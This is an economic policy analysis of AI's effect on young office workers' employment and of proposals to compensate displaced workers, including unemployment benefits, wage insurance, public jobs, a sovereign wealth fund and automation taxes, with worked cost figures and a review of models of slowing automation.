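Suppose a country had one million workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations in November 2022 and has 890,000 now, a fall of 11%. If employment in a comparison group grew by a fraction g over the same period, the number of missing jobs is

1,000,000 × (1 + g) − 890,000

The growth rates below come from the ADP sample.

| Comparison | Growth | Jobs expected | Jobs missing |
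|---|---|---|---|
| All workers aged 22 to 25 | −2% | 980,000 | 90,000 |
| No change since November 2022 | 0% | 1,000,000 | 110,000 |
| Workers of all ages | 6% | 1,060,000 | 170,000 |
| Workers aged 22 to 25 in less exposed occupations | 10% | 1,100,000 | 210,000 |

The lowest figure is the least useful because more than half of all workers aged 22 to 25 started out in exposed occupations, so any job losses AI caused among them also lower employment in the comparison group. Young workers in less exposed occupations are a better comparison, but using them can overstate the loss. For example, without AI, a million young people might have worked as programmers and another million as electricians. If AI leads 50,000 of them to become electricians instead of programmers, there will be 950,000 programmers and 1,050,000 electricians. The comparison would then show 100,000 missing jobs, even though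 all two million people are employed.

The choice of data source matters even more. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 13.2 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth in the ADP records, but only 2.2 points behind in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Per million workers, that is a shortfall of 132,000 jobs in the ADP records and 22,000 in the survey. The survey's margin of error runs from a shortfall of 55,000 jobs to a surplus of 11,000.

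The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the gap is more than 20 points in both. They disagree mostly on education, health and public administration, and changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of that. The payroll study is therefore fairly good evidence about young office workers, but multiplying its 19% by the number of young workers in the country would probably overstate the loss.

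### Why total employment has barely changed

Yale University's Budget Lab tracks whether the mix of occupations is changing unusually fast. One standard measure of change is the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix. It equals half the sum of the changes in each occupation's share of employment, with rises and falls both counted as positive. If clerks drop from 10% of workers to 8%, nurses rise from 5% to 7%, and other occupations' shares stay the same, the measure is 2%.

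The lab's first report, in 2025, covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Brookings, a Washington think tank whose researchers worked on the report, described the labour market as broadly stable. The lab's update of 14 October 2026 still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

This is compatible with the payroll study, whose first finding is that there is no widespread displacement. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. Even a shortfall of 21 jobs for every 100 that young workers in those groups held then would be at most about 1.2% of all employment (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21), which could easily go unnoticed in a measure of the whole workforce.

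Unemployment among recent graduates also did not spike in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu (2026) report this in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, using the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August. They were checking a concern raised by Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, that the class of 2026 might face the highest graduate unemployment in years. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not increase significantly either.

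Unemployment figures, however, don't capture people who settle for worse work. A graduate who hoped to be an analyst and now serves coffee counts as employed. Unemployment figures by occupation also leave out people who have never had a job, because the government classifies unemployed people by their last job.

AI might also lower pay before it removes jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. It found no detectable effect on employment, but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the occupations that use AI most. The decline was largest for low-paid service workers, whose wages had risen unusually fast just after the pandemic, so some of the decline may be a return to normal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between workers more and less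 exposed to AI.

### Other explanations for the missing jobs

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether this explained their results by adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. The gap in young people's employment between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI was 17.9 points before the adjustment and 17.8 after it. Their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not fully capture the effect on offices. But the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

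Interest rates are rising again, which will make later figures harder to interpret. Inquisitr's *U.S. employers shed 6,000 jobs even as unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve was widely expected to raise rates on 9 December, for the second time since September. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked that month's weak hiring to interest rates and inflation.

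Another explanation, that companies are correcting for hiring too many office workers during the pandemic, would explain only part of the decline. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the earlier rise by November 2022. The other 17 came afterward, when a simple correction should have stopped. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations also makes little difference.

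Education is a harder problem for the study because exposed occupations employ more graduates. Adjusting for this cuts the gap from 18 points to 9. In the sample of firms that starts in 2021, the gap falls from 19 points to 6, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Perhaps disrupted schooling during the pandemic made recent graduates less attractive to employers. But AI is also especially good at the kind of knowledge universities teach, and if that is why employers want fewer graduates, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Half the gap is therefore in doubt, and payroll records alone probably can't show which explanation is right.

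The choice of exposure score seems to matter less than people often think. Using five other scores, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10% to 13%. They got similar results with the Claude data in which Edlich and Slok found no effect on jobs. But Edlich and Slok looked at workers of all ages in each occupation, so they could easily have missed a fall among the youngest.

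### Forecasts of much larger losses

In May 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. That period ends in May 2030 at the latest, so figures from 2026 cannot refute the forecast. If the payroll study's gap kept growing by four points every eleven months, it would reach about 36% by May 2030. For half the jobs to disappear, employment would have to fall faster than it has so far, which is possible because AI systems are improving quickly. The comparison is rough because young workers in exposed occupations are not quite the same group as entry-level white-collar workers.

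Sanders has cited a larger estimate, published by his Senate committee staff in October 2025, that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, including 89% of fast-food and counter jobs. The staff produced the estimate by asking ChatGPT to judge how much of each job machines could do. This is closer to an exposure score than a forecast, because employers may keep workers whose jobs machines could do if the machines are too expensive or customers dislike them. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by only 0.7% over three years.

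### Choosing a trigger for a law

The most direct rule would pay people who can show that they lost their job because of AI. Trade Adjustment Assistance had a similar rule for imports. At first, tariff cuts had to be the major cause of rising imports, and imports the major cause of the job loss. In 1974 Congress changed the rule to require only that imports had "contributed importantly" to the job loss, and approvals became much more common. Congress could use the same wording for AI, but applications would be harder to check. Officials reviewing a trade case could look up import figures, but there are no public figures on, for example, how many insurance claims an insurer's software handles.

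Employers know more about why they cut jobs, but they have little reason to disclose it. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies filing notices of mass layoffs to tick a box if automation was a reason. Almost a year later, none had. Ticking the box carried no penalty, and companies would be even less willing to do it if it led to a tax or a severance bill. A law that relied on employers' stated reasons would probably make employers less honest about them, which would also make Challenger's count less reliable.

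Congress could instead list occupations where employment has fallen well behind a comparison group and pay anyone who loses a job in one of them. Nobody would have to prove why a particular worker was dismissed. Some money would go to people who lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an employer's bankruptcy, and workers whom AI replaced in unlisted occupations would get nothing. The list would also depend on the choice of comparison group, which can more than double the estimated job loss, as the worked example shows.

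The government does not yet have good enough data for such a list. The ADP records are private, household surveys are too small to follow young workers in a single occupation, and most states' wage records do not include a worker's occupation. Requiring employers to add occupation to the wage reports they already file would solve much of the problem. This change would not help a graduate whom nobody hired, because there is no lost wage to replace and no way to tell which applicant would have got the job. Help for that group would have to cover young jobseekers in general.

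The general unemployment rate is much easier to use, since the government publishes it every month and no single employer can manipulate it. But it can fall even when jobs are lost, if enough people leave the labour force. This happened in November 2026, when the rate fell to 4.0% as about 178,000 people left the labour force (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*).

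A trigger based on the unemployment rate would also act late. A bill from Senator Ron Wyden would allow 52 weeks of benefits when unemployment reaches 8.5%, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). The bill has separate help for people displaced by technology. For the rate to rise from 4.0% to 8.5%, more than seven million more people would have to be unemployed. Even if every job in the payroll study's shortfall, at most 1.2% of employment, had left someone unemployed, the rate would be only a little over 5%.

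A lower threshold would be triggered sooner, but every ordinary recession would also trigger it. If Congress tied a pause on data centres to such a threshold, the Federal Reserve's decisions on interest rates could start or end the pause even if AI had displaced no workers.

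## What replacing lost income would take

Once a law has defined which workers count as displaced, it has to specify what they will receive. Income replacement pays displaced workers all or part of the earnings they lose. In 2026, members of Congress proposed three different ways to help. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon would improve unemployment benefits, Casar would tax AI to create public jobs, and Sanders would give the public half the shares in large AI companies. Researchers have also studied wage insurance and a universal basic income, but neither appears to be in any of the three bills.

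| Instrument | Who qualifies | What they get | For how long | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits (Wyden) | People who lose a job through no fault of their own | About 75% of old pay, up to a limit | 26 weeks, or 52 at 8.5% unemployment | Payroll taxes on employers, then federal money |
| Wage insurance (existing US model) | Older displaced workers who take a worse-paid job | Half the gap between old and new pay | Up to two years | Federal budget |
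| Basic income | Every adult | Often $1,000 a month | Indefinitely | General taxes |
| Public jobs (Casar) | Adults hired with federal grants | Wages and health cover | As long as the grant lasts | Tax on AI companies |
| Public share fund (Sanders) | Everyone | About $1,000 a year at first | Indefinitely, if companies pay dividends | Half the shares in large AI companies |

### Longer and larger unemployment benefits

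Each American state runs its own unemployment insurance, funds it mostly through payroll taxes on employers, and sets its own limits on benefits. Florida has capped benefits at $275 a week and at times limited them to 12 weeks, for a maximum total of $3,300.

Wyden's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits. The weekly benefit would be at least 75% of the worker's average weekly earnings in their best-paid recent quarter, up to the state's maximum. That maximum could be no lower than two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage.

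Someone who earned a steady $60,000 a year made $15,000 each quarter, so the formula gives $865 a week, or $22,500 over 26 weeks. The weekly limit affects well-paid workers more. In a state where the average wage is $1,500 a week, the maximum could be as low as $1,000, and a programmer who earned $120,000 a year would get 43% of their old pay. Many of the office jobs most exposed to AI pay more than average, so the people Wyden has in mind may often reach the limit.

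The federal government would pay the full cost of extending benefits to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%. A separate programme, Transition Wages, would support people displaced by technological change while they retrain. Blake reports that it could add as many as 26 weeks, but also cites a Roll Call account of income support lasting up to two years. Officials would have to decide who had lost a job to technology, which is hard to establish. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* avoids that problem by calling for a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason.

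Wyden would also create a jobseeker's allowance for people outside the ordinary system, such as gig workers. The allowance might also help graduates who never found a job because of AI. An earlier version of the bill set it at $250 a week, according to Sen. Bennet's office. That comes to $13,000 a year, which is not much to live on.

To help pay for all this, Wyden proposes an excise tax on data-centre operators and an end to several of their tax breaks, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). An August white paper from the Senate Finance Committee (2026) discusses a tax "borne primarily by new data centers". If Congress halted data-centre construction until workers had help, it would also cut off much of the money for that help.

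Unemployment insurance works best for people who will soon find a similar job. Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that widespread displacement would also require other policies. A study of Pennsylvania workers who lost long-held jobs in the 1980s found that they still earned about 25% less than expected roughly five years later. For someone earning $60,000, a 25% loss would total $150,000 over ten years, nearly seven times what Wyden's 26 weeks of benefits would pay.

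### Wage insurance and retraining

Wage insurance is meant for this longer loss. It pays people who take a lower-paying job part of the difference between their old and new wages, so they gain by taking the work.

The United States has tried this on a small scale through Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers hurt by imports. Workers aged 50 or over whose new job paid less than about $50,000 a year could get half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years, with a total limit of around $10,000. Someone whose pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 would have received $10,000 in the first year, bringing their income to $50,000, and nothing in the second.

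Economists have measured the effect by comparing workers just old enough to qualify with workers just too young. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so this is stronger evidence than a comparison of people who chose the programme with people who didn't. Those who qualified were between 8 and 17 percentage points more likely to be in work at various times in the first two years, and earned about a quarter more in total over four years. They did better mainly because they returned to work sooner. The government probably recovered the cost through higher taxes and lower unemployment benefits.

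An earlier experiment in Canada had weaker results. It offered randomly chosen displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found a full-time job within six months. The offer raised full-time employment by only about four percentage points, and the effect soon faded. Wage insurance also depends on other jobs being available. It would suit a claims clerk who could become a hospital receptionist, but not if AI were replacing receptionists too.

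Retraining was the larger part of Trade Adjustment Assistance. Workers could get tuition and income support while they studied, and some received help with moving or health insurance. The Century Foundation has proposed expanding the programme to cover people who lose their jobs to technology. The Washington think tank Equitable Growth (2026) is more cautious and wants lawmakers to learn from past efforts, including those that "did not live up to their promises".

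Evaluations of the programme disagree. One for the US Department of Labor compared participants with similar people who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefits. Four years after losing their jobs, participants earned about $3,300 a year less than the comparison group. Many finished their courses during the recession that began in 2007, and participants may have come from industries in worse decline than the comparison group's.

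The economist Benjamin Hyman avoided the second problem by using differences between the government investigators who decided which groups of workers qualified. Some were more lenient than others, so similar workers could be accepted or refused largely by chance. Hyman found that accepted workers gave up about $10,000 in earnings while training but earned roughly $50,000 more in total over ten years than similar workers who were refused. By the tenth year, however, their annual earnings were no longer higher.

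Hyman's method is better at separating the programme's effect from the workers' circumstances, so retraining probably did help. But if the value of a new skill faded within ten years when the threat was imports, it may fade faster when AI can learn the new job too. Wyden's draft bill includes a pilot scholarship scheme, which would at least let the government test this before spending much.

### A basic income for everyone

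Under a universal basic income, the government pays every adult the same amount whether or not they work. Nobody has to prove that they lost a job to AI, and people who never had a job are covered too.

OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund, ran the largest American test of regular cash payments. It enrolled 3,000 people in Texas and Illinois who were aged 21 to 40 and had low or modest household incomes. Starting in late 2020, it gave 1,000 of them, chosen at random, $1,000 a month for three years, and gave $50 a month to the other 2,000 as a comparison group.

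People who got $1,000 a month worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group. Excluding the payments, they earned roughly $1,500 to $2,000 a year less, depending on the analysis, so most of the $12,000 a year was extra income. They spent more on food, rent and transport and had more leisure. They did not end up in noticeably better jobs, and early improvements in stress and mental health had faded by the second year.

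The trial is good evidence that a modest payment does not make most people stop working. It is weaker evidence about displaced workers, because participants received the money on top of what they already earned, while displaced workers would receive it after losing a wage. Participants also knew the payments would stop after three years, which gave them a reason to keep their jobs. The trial was also too small to show whether landlords would raise rents if everyone had another $1,000 a month.

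Alaska has paid residents a yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the payments had no clear effect on total employment, though more people worked part-time. Their study covers a whole state over decades, but the payments were too small to live on.

The main weakness of a $1,000 monthly payment is how little of a lost wage it can replace. For someone who earned $60,000 a year, it replaces 20%. It would help a family avoid destitution, but probably not keep up with its mortgage.

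### Public jobs and a tax on tokens

Casar's bill, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would offer displaced workers jobs. A new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor would give grants to states, towns, schools, non-profits and others to hire people to build housing, repair infrastructure, care for children and elderly people, and do other work. According to a summary by the policy-tracking service PRIA (*AI Tax and Work Protection Act*), the jobs would have to provide at least 30 hours of work a week, health insurance, and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave.

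The money would come from a tax on large AI companies. Each company would pay either a percentage of the market value of the tokens of text its models process or a percentage of its revenue from AI services and some deals with related companies, whichever is greater. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that the rates would be 2% on tokens and 3% on revenue when unemployment is 5% or less, and would rise with unemployment.

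According to PRIA, the bill uses U-4, a broader unemployment rate that includes people who have given up looking because they think there is no work for them. This avoids part of the problem with the ordinary rate, but it would still miss people who leave the labour force for other reasons, such as early retirement.

A 3% tax would raise $3 billion from every $100 billion in AI sales. If each public job cost $50,000 a year, including wages, insurance and supervision, that would pay for 60,000 jobs. A million jobs would cost $50 billion a year and require nearly $1.7 trillion in taxable sales, so the rate would have to rise a good deal in a serious crisis. A 10% tax could fund a million jobs from $500 billion in sales. Osmonbekov reports that the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo was willing to pay that rate on AI tokens.

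Casar argued in The American Prospect that the tax would slow job losses as well as pay for new jobs, but at the starting rates it would hardly slow the losses. A 3% tax would add only 15 cents an hour to the price of software that does a $30-an-hour clerk's work for $5 an hour. A tax high enough to save the clerk's job would also apply to AI that helps people do their work, unless officials could distinguish it from AI that replaces them.

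One provision of the bill is meant to tell them apart. A company that runs a freely downloadable model itself would owe the tax only if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs, according to Rep. Greg Casar's office in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). This would give employers a financial reason to say they were using the model for something else.

Weingarten joined Casar to announce the bill, and her union supports it. She evidently wants both a pause and jobs for displaced workers, but is seeking them through separate measures.

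Public job programmes have a mixed record. During the Depression, the Works Progress Administration employed more than three million people at its peak and left behind roads, schools and airports. In the 1970s, a federal programme paid local governments to hire unemployed people, but some governments used part of the money for staff they would have employed anyway. In 2018, David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes around the world and found that public job programmes did little to help people get ordinary jobs afterward.

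That finding matters less if ordinary jobs no longer exist, since public jobs would then replace them. PRIA says the Work Protection Administration would prioritize permanent jobs, which fits that purpose. But the bill's grants are competitive, so workers in a town with no capable non-profit or grant-writer might get nothing.

### Shares in AI companies

Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), would pay the public from AI companies' wealth even if nobody lost a job. It would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI models, data centres, computing equipment or advanced robotics. Each company would have to issue enough new shares for the government to own half of it. A company with 100 million shares, for example, would issue another 100 million to the government's fund. This would halve the stakes of existing owners,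 including pension funds.

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimated the fund's value at $7 trillion, based on June 2026 share prices and company valuations. The bill would let Congress spend up to 5% of the fund's average value each year. At $7 trillion, that would be up to $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for every person in the country.

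The fund might not have that much cash. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, reports that the fund could not sell its shares. Sanders expects to pay people from company dividends, Mollenkamp reports, but admits that many AI firms are not profitable. To pay the fund a 5% dividend, companies would have to pay their private shareholders the same rate, for a total of $700 billion a year. Large American companies typically pay dividends of a little over 1% of their share price. At 1%, the fund would receive $70 billion a year, or about $200 a person.

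Payments could also vary widely. The bill cites Alaska's fund as a model and lists its payments as $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. A displaced worker could not plan a household budget around an income that might fall by 70% in three years.

But the fund would tend to grow when AI companies prosper, which is probably also when they displace the most workers. A tax rate fixed in 2026 might turn out to be far too low, while a fund that owned half the shares would hold half the companies' value however much they grew. The idea also has unusual allies. Mollenkamp reports that Trump has talked of giving the public "pieces" of AI companies, and OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund.

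Sanders would spread the money across the whole population, so each displaced worker would get the same $1,000 as everyone else. If Congress instead paid all $350 billion to displaced workers who had earned $60,000 a year, it could replace 80% of pay for about seven million of them. The bill would allow this, since it lets Congress decide how to distribute the money and requires only that it go toward direct payments and a decent standard of living.

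### What it would cost

The number of people paid affects the cost far more than the size of each payment.

| Payment | People paid | Amount each, per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of a $20,000 pay cut | 1 million | $10,000 | $10 billion |
| 80% of a $60,000 wage | 1 million | $48,000 | $48 billion |
| A public job | 1 million | $50,000 | $50 billion |
| 5% of Sanders's fund | About 340 million | About $1,000 | $350 billion |
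| 80% of a $60,000 wage | 10 million | $48,000 | $480 billion |
| Basic income | About 267 million adults | $12,000 | $3.2 trillion |

Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* gives official estimates that the US government will collect $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes and $404 billion in corporate taxes in 2026. Replacing most of the wages of one million displaced workers would take about an eighth of the corporate tax total, which a country could afford, but doing so for ten million would take more than the entire total.

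Displacement would also reduce tax revenue. Employers and workers together pay about 15% of wages in payroll taxes, so if ten million people lost $60,000 jobs, the government would lose about $92 billion a year in those taxes alone. This lost revenue is one argument for taxing AI companies or owning part of them. In an essay Mollenkamp quotes, Amodei suggests paying for long-term income support through taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains.

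The $3.2 trillion cost of a basic income does not account for savings or taxes, so it overstates what the policy would take from better-off people. If the government raised taxes to recover the whole payment from the two-thirds of adults with the highest incomes, the remaining cost would be about $1.1 trillion. Cutting other benefits could save more, but would leave some poor families no better off. Even so, a basic income is an expensive way to replace lost wages. If AI had displaced ten million people, the government would initially be paying 26 other adults for each of them. Paying everyone $48,000, to match the 80% in the table, would cost $12.8 trillion, or roughly two-fifths of annual US economic output.

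### How long each would take to set up

If a pause on data centres lasted until displaced workers could claim help, its length would depend partly on how quickly the government could start paying them. The simplest payments are the fastest. In March 2020 Congress approved pandemic payments of $1,200 for most adults, and the first reached bank accounts about two weeks later. A basic income could use the same tax records, though people who had not filed returns would wait longer. Congress would probably spend years arguing over the cost before payments began.

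In 2020, Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits, partly because many states' old computer systems could not quickly calculate a percentage of each worker's wages. Most states were paying it within about a month, but some took much longer to pay gig workers, who were new to the system. Criminals stole about $100 billion from the pandemic programmes, partly because officials were rushing. Wyden's bill would require every state to calculate 75% of each worker's wages, and would give states until January 2028 to start. A pause that began in January 2027 and continued until the slowest state started would therefore last a year.

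Congress created wage insurance under Trade Adjustment Assistance in 2002, and it started a year later. Workers had to lose one job and find another before they could claim it, so a pause on AI that lasted until payments reached many people would take longer still.

A determined government can create simple public jobs quickly. The Civil Works Administration, a Depression emergency programme, hired about four million people between November 1933 and January 1934. Casar's bill would be slower. According to PRIA's summary, the bill's tax would start covering AI transactions a year after the bill passed, and officials would then have to run a grant competition before anyone was hired. Congress could save a year or more by lending the programme money before the tax took effect.

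Sanders's fund would take the longest to pay people, even though it has the shortest deadline. Its tax would start 90 days after the bill became law, and companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them by then, whereas AT&T had about two years to prepare for its 1984 break-up. Shareholders would also challenge the tax in court, and unprofitable companies might not pay dividends for years. FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) lists no action on the bill since it went to the Finance Committee in June.

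Some of this work could begin before anyone agrees on a pause. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about how many jobs AI will take does not justify delay. New computer systems for unemployment benefits would also help in an ordinary recession, and if they were ready before a pause began, a pause tied to those benefits could be much shorter.

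### What money does not replace

Losing a job can damage people's health as well as their income. Death rates among Pennsylvania men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs were at least 50% higher than expected in the following year, according to the economists Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter. Lost income and insecurity probably caused some of the extra deaths, so payments might prevent part of the harm.

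An experiment in refugee camps in Bangladesh measured the value of work separately from the value of the pay. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees to receive paid work, about the same amount of money without work, or neither, as a comparison group. Work improved people's mental wellbeing much more than cash did, and two-thirds of those with jobs were willing to keep working for a while without pay. The result is a reason to prefer public jobs or wage insurance over cash for people who are able to work, although refugees who are not normally allowed to work may value a job more than an American office worker would.

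Skill is harder to restore. A laid-off claims clerk who received full pay for two years would still gradually forget the details of insurance policies and gain none of the experience that leads to promotion. A payment based on the clerk's last wage also leaves out the raises that would have followed. This matters most to young workers, who have the most raises ahead of them.

A benefit also doesn't restore the bargaining power that workers had when an employer needed them. Sanders's bill deals with power most directly, because a public commission would vote the government's shares and send representatives to company boards. Sanders told reporters that these representatives could stop decisions likely to cause widespread job losses. But only one of the seven commissioners would represent labour, and the commission would have votes at the companies that sell AI, not at those that use it, such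 as an insurer deciding whether to dismiss its clerks. The commission would also have to weigh the clerks' jobs against the fund's income, since payments to the public would grow as AI companies sold more software to replace clerks.

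## Whether slowing AI is better than compensating workers

A government worried about displaced workers can let AI spread and compensate the workers it harms, or slow AI down so that it harms fewer workers at once. Which is better depends partly on the size of the effects and partly on what counts as an improvement when some people gain and others lose.

### Whether the winners have to pay

Suppose new software makes an insurer and its customers $50 million a year better off and costs a thousand claims clerks $30 million. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a change counts as an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. The software passes the Kaldor-Hicks test because the winners could give the clerks $30 million and keep $20 million. It passes even if they give the clerks nothing. Under the older and stricter Pareto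 test, a change must make somebody better off and nobody worse off, so the software passes only if the clerks actually get the money.

People who say "not until workers are protected" are applying the second test, at least for workers, which requires that the losers actually be compensated. Governments more often use the first, which requires only that the winners could compensate them, for example when they compare the costs and benefits of a new road. The usual defence is that over many such decisions most people gain more than they lose. That is less convincing if AI harms the same office workers each time, and a clerk still has rent to pay if the insurer could have compensated them but didn't.

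Almost nothing passes the Pareto test. A pause on AI would also fail, because it would leave some patients and construction workers worse off than they would have been without it. Using the test to support a pause requires assuming that clerks are entitled to their present wages but patients are not entitled to future medicines. Some people would accept this because losing what one has is usually worse than missing a gain, but it is a moral assumption that is not part of the test.

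In theory AI could pass both tests. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a case where AI replaces one group of workers and makes another more productive. Total output rises, so the government can tax the second group enough to keep the first at its old wage and still leave the second better off. According to *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022), a government that could pay each person according to their loss would have no reason to tax or restrict the technology.

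Governments usually can't compensate displaced workers properly, because they don't know which workers automation has harmed or how much each has lost. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) cites an estimate that Trade Adjustment Assistance payments rose by less than one cent for every dollar workers lost to import competition. Much of the economic case for slowing automation starts from this failure to compensate people.

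### The case for a small, temporary tax

Lehr and Restrepo model the economy as a set of islands, each standing for a kind of job. As a new technology does the work on some islands more and more cheaply, wages there fall, and workers leave only slowly. Using evidence on routine jobs in the United States since 1985, they estimate that about 2.7% of the affected workers moved to other work each year. The affected workers' incomes fell by 12% between 1985 and 2000.

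A tax on the technology supports the wages of people who are still stuck in the affected jobs, and the government can lower it as they leave. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best tax would have been 7.5% to 10% in the first decade. In their fastest phase-out, it would have fallen to 1% by 2020. The tax would have removed the affected workers' entire loss, which they put at 1% to 3% of lifetime welfare.

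Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, focus on workers who cannot borrow. A displaced clerk may expect to earn a decent wage again in five years, but no bank will lend against those future earnings, so the family must cut spending now. Firms decide how fast to automate without considering that workers lose income when they need it most. Beraja and Zorzi would therefore slow automation even if the government did not care about inequality. In their main calculation, the time to reach half of all eventual automation rises from 16 years to 22.

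In Beraja and Zorzi's model, slowing automation with a tax gives the affected workers the equivalent of a permanent 0.80% rise in spending, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. The tax alone therefore fails the Pareto test, though Beraja and Zorzi show that in principle a government could combine it with job programmes so that nobody lost. To help the affected workers as much through wage supplements, the government would have to give each of them about $20,000, twice the maximum paid under the American wage insurance scheme.

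Costinot and Werning justify a tax on robots on the grounds that the government sees what people earn but not why. If it is generous to everyone on a low income, some people who could earn more will choose to work less. A tax on robots avoids this by raising the wages of the workers robots compete with. They used estimates of how robots had changed American wages, and in the published version of their paper they put the best tax at 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, according to *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022). Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off."

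*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) uses similar reasoning, but in its model young people can choose their occupation. Workers already in routine jobs can't switch, so a robot tax helps them until they retire. Young people can train for something else, and a government promise to protect routine jobs forever would discourage them from doing so.

| Model | What keeps workers from adjusting | Best tax at first | How the tax changes |
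|---|---|---|---|
| Lehr and Restrepo | Few find other work each year | 7.5% to 10% | As low as 1% after 35 years |
| Beraja and Zorzi | They can't borrow while they move | 5%, rising to 7% | About zero by year 25 |
| Costinot and Werning | Their skills are fixed | 1% to 3.7% | May fall as robots spread |
| Rebelo and colleagues | They can't change occupation | 5.1% in the first decade | 2.2%, then 0.6%, then zero |

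These taxes are small because they only need to stop automation that is barely worthwhile. Suppose a clerk costs $30 an hour and software does the same work for $29. The employer saves a dollar an hour by switching, while the clerk may lose years of income. A 10% tax raises the software's price to $31.90, so the clerk keeps the job. If the software costs $5, the tax raises its price to only $5.50 and the employer still buys it, but the switch saves $25 an hour, which could fund compensation for the clerk. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo likewise favour an automation tax because the least useful automation displaces workers while adding little to productivity.

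A halt would block the $5 software as well as the $29 software, and it would raise no money. Lehr and Restrepo tested a similar case, in which the technology itself improved more slowly, and found no gain to society for routine jobs, even with no tax in place. In a working-paper version of their study, Costinot and Werning also conclude that technological progress is always welcome, even when a government has only limited taxes. The data-centre moratorium looks worse than a tax by this reasoning, because the extra money customers paid for scarce computing would go to the owners of existing data centres.

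*The AI Layoff Trap*, a 2026 paper, argues that firms that lay off workers ignore the cost to other firms, which lose those workers as customers. A tax on automated tasks can correct this, but the paper notes that displaced workers still get nothing if the government returns the revenue to firms.

### What would strengthen the case for slowing down

Most of these estimates are based on robots and routine work, which changed over decades. AI may spread much faster. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) compares a slow and a fast path to the same endpoint, where machines do 35% of all work. AI goes from 10% to 90% of its eventual use in 14.6 years on the slow path and 4.4 years on the fast one.

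Speed matters in his model because the economy can retrain and re-employ only a limited number of people each year, about 2.6% of the workforce in his main case. On the fast path the queue gets longer, and the share of displaced workers who give up and leave the labour force for good rises from 8% to 26%.

The fast path also brings the benefits of AI sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that this makes up for the harm only if AI eventually raises labour productivity by at least 7.2%, or 12% if the free time of people who stop working is not counted as a benefit. He compares these thresholds with three outside estimates of AI's effect, which are about 1.4%, 4.1% and 9.4%. The fast path is justified only under the highest estimate, and only if free time is counted.

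That is fairly strong support for slower adoption, though neither of his paths includes a halt. In his model, if the economy could absorb twice as many people a year, the threshold would fall from 7.2% to 3.4%, and the middle estimate would be enough too. A government that expanded retraining well would therefore have less reason to slow AI.

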